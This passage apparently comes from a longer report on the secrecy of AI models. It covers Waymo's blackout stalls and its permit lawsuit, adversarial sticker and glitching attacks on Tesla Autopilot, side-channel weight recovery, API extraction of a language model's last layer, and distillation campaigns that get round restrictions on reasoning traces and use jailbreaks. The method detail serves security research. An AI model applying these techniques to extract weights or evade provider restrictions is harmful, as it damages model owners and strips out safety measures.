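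A power cut, not an attack, caused the largest stoppage. On 20 December 2025 nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars coped for some hours, but from about 5 pm they sent remote staff far more requests for confirmation than usual. The staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area, and the company counted 1,593 stops there of two minutes or longer. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of these, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves fewer than 64 stops, which is consistent with the Los Angeles Times's figure of more than 60 cars that people had to move.

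The blackout, unlike a single coning, showed that enough requests for help from many places at once can stop cars that have nothing wrong with them, because all the cars draw on one pool of remote assistants. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer. A different problem arose on the Fourth of July in 2026, when about a dozen Waymos got stuck in the crowds and road closures after the fireworks, some until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

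Most of these remedies help cars avoid trouble or get out of it sooner. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American organisation for police leaders, also advises officials to work with the companies on geofencing, or programming the cars to avoid certain places. None of these measures requires keeping the cars' caution secret.

### The permit file

Waymo had meanwhile gone to court to keep other information about its cars secret. In early 2021 it had sent the DMV a long application to deploy them, marked confidential, and had then answered the department's follow-up questions. In October 2021 the DMV told Waymo that someone, whose identity never became public, had requested the file under California's public records law. Waymo redacted parts of it, then withdrew some of the redactions after the requester objected. The DMV then said it would release everything unless a court stopped it,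 and Waymo sued on 21 January 2022.

The withheld parts covered how Waymo plans to handle emergencies, what it would do if a taxi drove somewhere it wasn't supposed to go, the car's limits in San Francisco's tunnels and on its tight curves and steep hills, and descriptions of crashes. *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, gives this list and adds that Waymo also blacked out some of the DMV's own questions. In the terms of the IET's guidance, the withheld material is expected behaviour, limitations and operating constraints.

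According to Kennedy's article in a University of Richmond law journal, Waymo claimed in its complaint that publication would give competitors "unique insight" into its approach, and listed the ways it guarded the material, including confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees could see it. Waymo also predicted a "chilling effect", saying companies would be reluctant to invest in a state that gave away their secrets. Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* argued that accounts of crashes and injuries look more like embarrassments than trade secrets, and that secrecy would leave the DMV as the only outsider checking Waymo's safety claims.

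Nobody made that argument to the judge. In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Judge Shelleyanne Chang of Sacramento County Superior Court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court has heard the full case. She had to weigh Waymo's likelihood of winning against the harm to each side in the meantime. On the first point, California law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice", and she had no evidence of either. On the second, she found that disclosure would greatly harm Waymo and that waiting would harm no one else. The DMV had filed a notice that it did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared.

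The ruling therefore barely addresses whether the public should have had the file. O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court decision provides roadmap for protecting trade secret information* (2022), a law firm's commentary, notes that a court could still have ordered disclosure later. Judge Chang's reasoning also doesn't support the IET's advice, because it concerns competitors and never mentions anyone who might use the information to make a car fail.

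### What a bystander can find out

Anyone who followed Waymo's cars for a few evenings could see some of what the company withheld, such as which hills and tunnels the cars avoided. Bystanders could also witness crashes on public roads. Some of the withheld information is public by law. The CPUC requires companies in its deployment programme to disclose the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself, and the DMV describes each company's domain on its website. Withholding the file kept Waymo's reasons and measurements from its competitors, but people could still see how the cars behaved.

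How much a bystander learns by watching depends on how often the behaviour occurs. If a car shows it on a fraction p of trips, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trips is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An event that happens on one trip in twenty has about a 95% chance of occurring at least once in sixty trips, while one that happens once in a million trips has a 0.006% chance. Waymo says that it makes tens of thousands of driverless paid trips a day in California. At 20,000 a day, the company would see a one-in-a-million event about every fifty days.

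Attackers can also create rare situations deliberately. Traffic cones rarely end up on car bonnets by accident, but Safe Street Rebel learned how a driverless taxi responds by putting one there. A limitation therefore counts as observable if people can see it in ordinary use or can provoke it easily and with little risk. Only behaviour that is both rare and hard to stage remains hidden.

Some limitations can be discovered safely only through private testing. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped, according to Smart Cities Dive. Nobody could have predicted the dragging from watching Cruise's cars in traffic, or tested for it in the street without injuring someone, but a company can test for it with a dummy or in a simulator. Testing can also show how a backup system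 takes over when the main computer fails. CleanTechnica's *Waymo sues the California DMV to keep driverless crash data secret* (2022) lists this among the details that Waymo wanted to protect. Such results can meet the first of the four conditions for hiding a limitation, and some also meet the second. For instance, the number of simultaneous requests that would overwhelm the remote staff would be useful to anyone planning a larger version of Walz's prank.

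Waymo's practice doesn't follow this line. At a hearing in January 2026, it claimed that its figures on the blackout stops were confidential, though people all over the city had seen and photographed the stops. Three weeks later it published the figures voluntarily, but reserved the right to keep such data secret in its regular reports. Keeping the figures secret would mainly have hidden the scale of the problem from the people who had to deal with it.

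Firefighters and police also need to know how to stop a driverless car. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of a Phoenix suburb where Waymo operates, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies should agree on one standard procedure, so that crews don't have to guess how to immobilise a car, open its doors and contact the remote staff. The companies would have to give that procedure to every fire station and police force in the cities they serve, so it would be unlikely to stay secret.

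## Driver-assistance computers: what opening the hardware adds

Anyone can put a traffic cone on a Waymo, but Waymo owns the car and keeps its computer. A private car with driver assistance belongs to its buyer, who can remove the computer and work on it for months, as can anyone who buys the part second-hand. Since the computer contains the model, confidentiality depends on how well the maker has locked the hardware. How much that matters depends on what an attacker gains from access.

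A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it goes wrong. Tesla calls its version Autopilot, and at least two research teams have broken into the computer that runs it.

### Stickers at an intersection

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes work on a Model S with software from 2018. The lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, already had full control of the Autopilot computer through flaws it had found earlier. Tesla had not encrypted the computer's software, so the researchers could see how it prepared the camera images, what each neural network did, and how it sent commands to the steering. They were surprised that one large network processed most of the visual information. A separate network detected water on the windscreen and produced a score between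 0 and 1, which controlled the wipers.

The researchers did not get the parameters in a usable form, because Tesla had converted the networks to 8-bit arithmetic and compiled some layers in a private format. They therefore treated the networks as black boxes, but their access let them test images directly by inserting one just before a network and reading the result just after it. Each try took at least a second, which was too slow for methods that estimate the gradient or train a substitute network. They instead used a search method in which 50 patterns of noise gradually move towards the best ones found so far. The resulting noise raised the rain score of a dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204 and started the wipers, although the image looked almost the same. A television in front of the car, showing a texture a little like water, also started the wipers.

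The lane tests were more serious. The researchers first tried to make the car overlook a lane marking, but this worked only with patches so conspicuous that they expected any driver to notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and half-covered lines, so they tried the opposite, reasoning that a network that accepts very poor markings may also accept false ones. Three tiny squares added to a camera image were enough to make the network detect a false marking. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, steering itself, treated them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane.

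Neither the wiper attack nor the lane attack requires breaking into the target car. The team opened a car only for research, which probably saved them a good deal of time because they could check a layout of squares on the computer before going outside. But the car shows the driver which lanes it has recognised, so a patient owner with tape and an empty car park could have made similar experiments without opening the hardware.

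Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla said that the stickers were not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. This makes the driver the safeguard, like the light curtain in front of the factory's robot arm. But a driver is less reliable than a light curtain, especially after an hour without incident, and Tesla's argument holds only if drivers know that the car may follow lines that aren't there.

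In the most dangerous result, the researchers used the Autopilot computer to steer the car with a wireless gamepad, even at high speed when the adaptive cruise control was on. The attack exploited a failure of access control, not a weakness in the networks. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, before it received the report. A software update could repair this kind of failure, which is much easier than training a network not to be fooled by stickers.

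### Getting past the encryption

Later generations of the computer encrypt their storage and check that their software is genuine before running it. A team at the Technical University of Berlin bypassed these protections with voltage glitching, which means briefly lowering a chip's supply voltage to cause an error. If the error occurs during a security check, the chip may accept software it should have rejected.

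According to the abstract of the team's December 2023 talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), the attack gave them full control and let them extract any code and user data. They also extracted the unit's unique key, which the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The tools cost 600 euros, according to Notebookcheck. Tesla had not responded publicly when *Hackster* published its report, *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*.

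*Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, covers Hardware 4, the generation that Tesla introduced in 2023. The car downloads the weights in encrypted form, and the computer decrypts them only inside protected memory. The researchers nevertheless list the key to the weights among the things an attacker can extract, though the chip's most basic keys seem to be safe. Much the same attack had worked on the previous generation, and they found no new defences against it in Hardware 4.

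The researchers present no attack on the car's driving, though they name the search for adversarial examples as one use for this kind of access. They expect the access to disappear as manufacturers improve the hardware. Its loss would hinder attackers, but also outsiders who want to check what the car records about its owner or investigate crashes.

### What the weights are worth

A simple model shows why an attacker would go to this trouble. Suppose that a detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

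s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

The image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the full range, which nobody would notice.

An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and all of them together add

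10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0

An attacker who doesn't know the weights has to choose the directions at random. About half of the changes raise the score, half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The typical size of what is left grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

√10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01

An invisible change of a given size is therefore a hundred times as effective with the weights as without them, and a random change is as likely to move the score the wrong way as the right way. Trying more random patterns hardly helps, because if the attacker needs a shift of 0.5, a pattern would have to land 50 standard deviations from the average. The advantage of having the weights also grows with the size of the picture, and would be a factor of about 1,100 for the Tesla's camera images, which had 1280 by 960 pixels.

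Real networks are not this simple, but many of them respond to small changes in the input roughly as if they were. In a well-known example by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, which Tencent reprints, adding faint computed noise to a picture changes a network's classification from panda, with 57.7% confidence, to gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

Secret weights give much less protection if the attacker can read the score and test one pixel at a time. At Tencent's speed of one query a second, an attacker can find all 10,000 weights in less than three hours, but a single step of the attack on a full camera image would take two weeks.

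Partial knowledge also helps an attacker. If the attacker has the right direction for 60% of the pixels and the wrong one for 40%, the shift is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is a fifth of the shift with full knowledge but twenty times the shift from guessing.

### Borrowing another model's weights

An attacker can get such partial knowledge without touching the car. Networks that learned the same task from similar pictures often rely on similar features, so a change to an image that fools one network is more likely than not to push another toward the same error. In a transfer attack on a car, the attacker can use a public sign detector as a substitute for the car's own network, print a pattern that fools it, and try that pattern on the real car.

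*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that signs made without access to the target model consistently fooled one commercial car's system in real driving. If every car could be fooled this way, keeping the parameters secret would provide almost no protection against such signs.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how often attacks transfer to commercially sold cars. They used the three published attacks that could hide a sign from a detector with a printed pattern and had already transferred in physical tests. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Their success rates were close to the published ones for two attacks and higher for the third. They computed patterns against two public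 detectors, for a STOP sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

The four cars were models from 2023 or 2024. One could recognise both signs, one only the STOP sign, and two only the speed limit sign, giving five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two substitutes for each pair made 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park in afternoon sunshine. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

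The attack failed on all three runs in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked on all three in the other two, both of which involved the same car's recognition of the STOP sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer.

Three runs are not many, since a pattern that works one time in three would fail all three about 30% of the time. But bad luck is unlikely to explain 84 failures in 84 runs.

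### Memory as a defence

The researchers found a possible reason for the failures by showing the cars a sign for one to three seconds and then hiding it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past the place where it had stood. Because such a car needs to recognise a sign only once, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

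If there are m such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, then, roughly,

sign stays hidden: pᵐ

false sign appears: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time, while a false sign succeeds about 97%. Tencent also found it easier to add a lane than to remove one, although for a different reason. Adding a lane took a few stickers, while removing one took patches that any driver would see.

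This formula also suggests that the test's low speed made the attack harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign at 5 mph, and less than four at 30 mph. A faster car has fewer chances to recognise the sign, so some of the patterns that failed on the roof might work on a street.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that showed no memory resisted all six attacks on its STOP sign, and the car that the attacks fooled did have a memory. The difference between the cars' secret models and the public substitutes probably explains some of the failed attacks, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

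Wang and colleagues also calculated how often the attacks would succeed against academic models with this kind of memory added. Even with the parameters, two of the three hiding attacks would succeed only 6.6% and 5.2% of the time, and the third 45.1%. When they transferred the attacks to six other academic models, the rates were between 11% and 14.5%. So having the parameters clearly helped only one of the three attacks. But the inventors of these attacks hadn't known about the memory. An attacker who knew about it and had the parameters could concentrate on the distances at which the pattern is weakest, and would probably succeed more often.

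An attacker gains less from having the parameters when creating a false sign than when hiding a real one. By the same calculation, the version of one attack that creates a sign would succeed 87.6% of the time with the parameters and 64.2% of the time by transfer. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding, so it is an open question whether real cars are that easy to fool with false signs.

### What secrecy bought the car makers

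An attacker who prints one published pattern without testing it will usually fail, probably in part because the parameters are secret. But an attacker targeting a particular model of car can rent one and test all six patterns in an afternoon. On the vulnerable car, two of the six worked every time. As with Cylance, an attacker who can test in private doesn't need a method that works on average.

The researchers also found the most important design detail, the car's memory of signs, easily, using a sign, a stopwatch and a borrowed car. A car maker loses little if everyone knows about this memory, because an attacker who knows still has to hide the sign at every moment. The memory is therefore a good example of a defence that satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

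Wang and colleagues kept only the model of the vulnerable car confidential, by agreement with the companies, and warned its maker. They published a list of five models that includes the four they tested, so withholding the name stops casual pranksters but not someone willing to rent and test up to five cars. Owners also can't tell whether their car is the vulnerable one, though this does them little harm as long as they watch for STOP signs themselves.

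### Listening to the chip

Encryption doesn't fully protect a model's weights, because a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. While the chip calculates, its power consumption and the electromagnetic signals around it vary slightly with the numbers it is handling, a kind of leak called a side channel. To recover a weight, an attacker feeds the chip many known inputs and records these signals. The attacker then predicts how the signals should have varied for each possible value of the weight, of which there are only 256 if the weight is 8-bit. The value whose prediction best matches the recordings is probably right.

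The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack, BarraCUDA, that recovered parameters in this way from an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for running AI in devices. The attack took about 15 million measurements over ten days, and the attacker had to know the model's architecture already.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the architecture of a model running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices. The attack determined the type and settings of each layer with an average accuracy of 99.91%. In one of the rare errors, the team mistook a layer of 965 nodes for one of 963. The method compares the chip's signals with those of up to 5,530 candidate layers. This takes about three hours for each layer of the network, so a network of 75 layers takes more than nine days. The method doesn't recover the weights, but the architecture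 alone would help someone build a closer substitute for a transfer attack. The team reported the problem to Google.

The number of measurements an attacker needs is falling quickly. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They needed at most about 300,000 measurements on average, because they modelled together the 32 parallel threads that work on the same weights. They also detected signals from a desktop graphics card one metre away, through glass, but they describe that work as exploratory. A car's networks have vastly more weights, but if a developer has adapted a public model by changing only a small set of its weights, the attacker needs to recover only that set.

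Other teams have used side channels to spy on the user. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, target the data fed into a model on the Edge TPU, and point out that such devices often process biometric or medical images. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a small language model. With 97.2% accuracy, they could tell which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model was producing. They had trained their attack on recordings of the same 50 words.

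Most defences require changes to the chip, its firmware or the compiler, so they come too late for devices people already own. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) propose one that requires only a change in training. The developer trains several versions of each layer, all about equally accurate, and the device picks among them at random each time it runs, so the attacker's measurements mix several sets of weights. In the strongest setting, leakage fell below the usual detection threshold for most of the network and accuracy changed by less than 1%, but the model became larger and slower.

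A safety engineer might object to this because, with two versions of each of 60 layers, the device can run in 2⁶⁰ configurations (about a billion billion), too many to test. Average accuracy may be fine while a few configurations fail to detect a kneeling worker.

All of these attacks on weights and layers, except the one-metre experiment, need long, close access to a working unit. A locked cabinet in a guarded factory prevents most of this access, and data centres add trusted hardware to their locked doors. A car maker can't lock up a computer it has sold, but glitching that computer to get the key looks much quicker than measuring the weights one by one.

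### Scrapped computers

Old car computers are sold through the ordinary trade in used parts. The IET warns about units turning up on eBay, and the Berlin team bought its Autopilot board intact from a local scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* reports that the team, in separate work on a Tesla's entertainment system, found the test car's recent locations, contacts, call logs and calendar appointments. A discarded car computer can therefore expose information about its former owner as well as its maker.

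Deleting the files on a retired unit doesn't reliably erase them, because a delete command usually removes only the entry that records where a file is. The contents stay until something overwrites them. Overwriting is also unreliable on flash memory, which spreads new data over different cells to reduce wear and may leave old copies in places that ordinary software can't reach. Whoever retires the unit has to either use the memory's own erase function, if it has a dependable one, and check the result, or shred the chips.

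Destroying the key is quicker. If the computer has encrypted everything from its first day, erasing a key of a few dozen bytes makes the rest unreadable. This works under several conditions:

- The computer never stored the data in unencrypted form.
- No other copy of the key exists, for instance in a backup.
- Nobody extracted the key while the unit was in use.
- The hardware has a way to destroy it.

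Engineers need to consider the last condition when they design the chip. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that Hardware 4 keeps its storage key in memory that the chip can write only once. This is a sensible protection against tampering, but an ordinary delete command can't clear such memory, so the designers have to provide another way to make the key unusable. That method also requires a working unit. After a crash bad enough to scrap the car, the unit may not switch on, and the only option then is to physically destroy it.

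The key that identifies the car to Tesla's servers is easier to deal with, because the company can stop accepting it once it learns that the car has gone to the scrapyard.

Careful disposal does much less to protect the weights. Cars of one generation that run the same software presumably have the same networks, so wiping one computer does not stop an attacker who can buy another, or a whole car. Destroying old units protects the weights well when the maker controls all the others, as a supplier of machine guards to a few power plants might. Careful disposal of a mass-market car's computer mainly benefits the previous owner.

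Erasure can also come too soon. The Berlin team complains in its abstract that Autopilot's protection already keeps outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash. If an insurer or scrapyard destroys the key the day after the accident, nobody can recover that data, so investigators have to get their copy first.

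## Copying a language model through its public interface

Unlike a car maker, which has to give every buyer a copy of its AI model, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run their models in data centres. Their customers only send text over the internet and get text back. Programs do this through an application programming interface (API), which takes a query and returns the model's answer, usually for a small fee. Customers can't hold a probe to the chip, but the answers depend on the model's weights and so carry information about them, and a determined customer can collect millions of answers.

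Model extraction means using the answers a model gives through its public interface to recover either its weights or the behaviour they produce. For a small model, solving a few equations is enough to find the weights. Researchers have recovered the weights of only a single layer in large language models, but American companies and agencies now accuse Chinese competitors of copying such models' abilities on an industrial scale.

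### Solving for the weights

The easiest model to copy is a weighted sum, like the simple image detector in the section on cars, plus a constant b. With three inputs, the score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants this way, and its API returns the exact score for any three numbers. The attacker has four unknowns to find and needs four queries:

| Query (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Score | Result |
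|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | b = 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | w₁ = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | w₂ = 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.9 | w₃ = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

The attacker can now score any applicant without asking the bank. The same method takes d + 1 queries for a model with d inputs. Using zeros and ones makes the arithmetic easy, but any four queries will work unless the four points lie in one plane, because then at least one of the answers follows from the others.

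Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on commercial services that trained models for customers and then answered queries about them. Many of these models reported a probability p instead of the score s, but the attacker can convert one into the other:

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.55, for example, corresponds to a score of 0.2. The researchers trained models in their own Amazon accounts and extracted them through the API. The copies took 650 and 1,485 queries, the longer attack lasted two and a half minutes, and both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At another service, BigML, the models were decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions and have no equation to solve. The researchers used the confidence values to identify which branch an input had reached. The larger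 tree took 4,013 queries, which cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars at BigML's prices.

Returning only the model's decisions makes copying harder but does not prevent it. An attacker who sees only "approve" or "refuse" can take one applicant of each kind, ask about the point halfway between them, and keep halving the interval that contains the boundary. Ten answers locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. From enough points on the boundary, the attacker can calculate the weights, apart from their overall scale, which doesn't affect any decision. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using decisions alone needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model. At the minimum price Google then set for such queries, 100,000 of them would have cost $50.

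### One layer of a language model

A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, and between the layers are operations that nobody can undo by solving linear equations. The last step, however, is as simple as the bank's model. The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next one, it condenses the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, the hidden vector h. It multiplies this by a table of weights W to get a score for every token it knows:

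scores = W · h

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The hidden vectors of Meta's LLaMA models, whose design is public, have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the model's size. So a model computes a long list of scores, one for each token, from a much shorter list of numbers, and the attack exploits this.

Take a model that knows five words and has a hidden vector of two numbers. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

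| Word | Secret weights | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| no | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| never | −1, 2 | −1 | 3 | −5 |
| stop | 2, 1 | 7 | 4 | 10 |

The third column is exactly twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two columns, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The attacker therefore keeps sending prompts until each new column is a combination of earlier ones. The number of columns needed to produce all the others is the width of the hidden vector.

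The first two columns also contain the secret weights, mixed by an unknown rule (a linear transformation) that is the same for every word. In these columns "yes" has the pair (3, 1), "no" has (1, 2) and "maybe" has (4, 3), so "maybe" is still the sum of "yes" and "no", as it is in the secret column. More queries won't reveal the rule, since a model with the mixed weights and hidden vectors adjusted to compensate would give the same scores.

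Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, carried out this attack on models that OpenAI was selling. No API they knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose, which is useful for steering the output. The researchers added the same large bias B to four tokens at a time, so that these appeared in the top five next to the model's real favourite. If y is the value that the API reports and z the underlying score, then for a boosted token i and the favourite r

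zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

Repeating this for other tokens fills in the rest of the list. Because of rounding errors, each new list always adds a little, so the researchers looked for the point where the additions suddenly became tiny. They checked the method on six open models and got the width right, or wrong by one, for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

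The costs for the OpenAI models were as follows:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed all five widths. The researchers withheld the widths of the two models still in use at OpenAI's request. Both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before publication to block the attack or make it more expensive.

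Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding customers from setting a bias and reading probabilities in the same query. This would slow the attack but not stop it. A customer who can't see probabilities can still raise the bias on a token until the model chooses it, and the bias required reveals how far the token's score was behind the top score. The best version of this attack takes 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of one. Removing the bias setting would stop all the attacks in the paper, but customers use it for legitimate work. Adding noise to the scores would also help, but would reduce accuracy. A provider could also pad the hidden vector with random numbers so that the model appears wider than it is.

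The attack reveals little that would help anyone make a model fail. The width is a clue to a model's total size, and the last layer holds a small share of the parameters, about 2% in the smallest LLaMA model. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the one before it. The large extraction campaigns that companies have reported since then target models' answers rather than their parameters.

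The paper is still useful evidence on secrecy, because OpenAI had deliberately withheld its models' widths while selling access that revealed them for no more than about $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues found the same flaw at about the same time, so keeping quiet about it would probably not have protected anyone for long. Fixing the APIs did more to keep the widths confidential than not publishing them.

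### Copying the abilities instead

In distillation, a developer writes a large number of prompts, collects the answers of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to answer in the same way. The student's weights and architecture can be completely different from the teacher's. The imitation of Proofpoint's email filter was a small case of distillation.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, distinguishes this practice from "adversarial" distillation. The Forum's main safety concern in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is that the copy may acquire the original model's core abilities without its safety measures. This is plausible because a million programming answers used to train a copy would include very few examples of the original refusing to help with a weapon.

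Besides answering questions, a teacher model can create practice tasks for the student model and grade its attempts. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. Current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a student trained on these steps learns the method as well as the result. Providers restrict access to the steps for this reason. One way around the restriction is to give the model a finished answer and ask it to write reasoning that might have led there.

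Distillation can transfer selected skills cheaply, but it also has limits. Reuters notes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times) that it can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for powerful computers.

### Anthropic's account

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they obtained over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaching its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

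According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted to copy the model's ability to program and use software tools. DeepSeek's prompts asked for imagined reasoning, grades, and politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek wanted the politically safe replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

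Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. Anthropic then released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

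Anthropic published none of the records behind these claims, so outsiders can't check them. It also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the three firms and uses the same post to argue for controls on chip exports to China. But the claims are specific enough to contest, and TechInformed reported that none of the firms had replied publicly when its article appeared. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

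The number of exchanges is good evidence of copying if the attribution is right, but weak evidence of how much the copies improved. Anthropic asserts that these developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Establishing that would require comparing a student model trained on the American models' answers with one trained without them.

### Washington's accusations and the replies

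On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told federal agencies in National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He alleged that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The administration promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten any Chinese laboratory.

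The State Department then sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai criticised such steps as carrying a domestic American agenda into diplomacy. In July American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing definite. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

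The most detailed accusations came on 8 September in advisory AA26-251A from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. For each company, the agencies list the American models it targeted and the skills it wanted. Moonshot's list has 18 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

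SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory as saying that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of its V3 and R1 models, and that its targets included Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released the first versions of V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025, before any of those three came out, so their answers can only have gone into later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the value of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and the older GPT-4 variants are the only models listed that could have contributed to that version.

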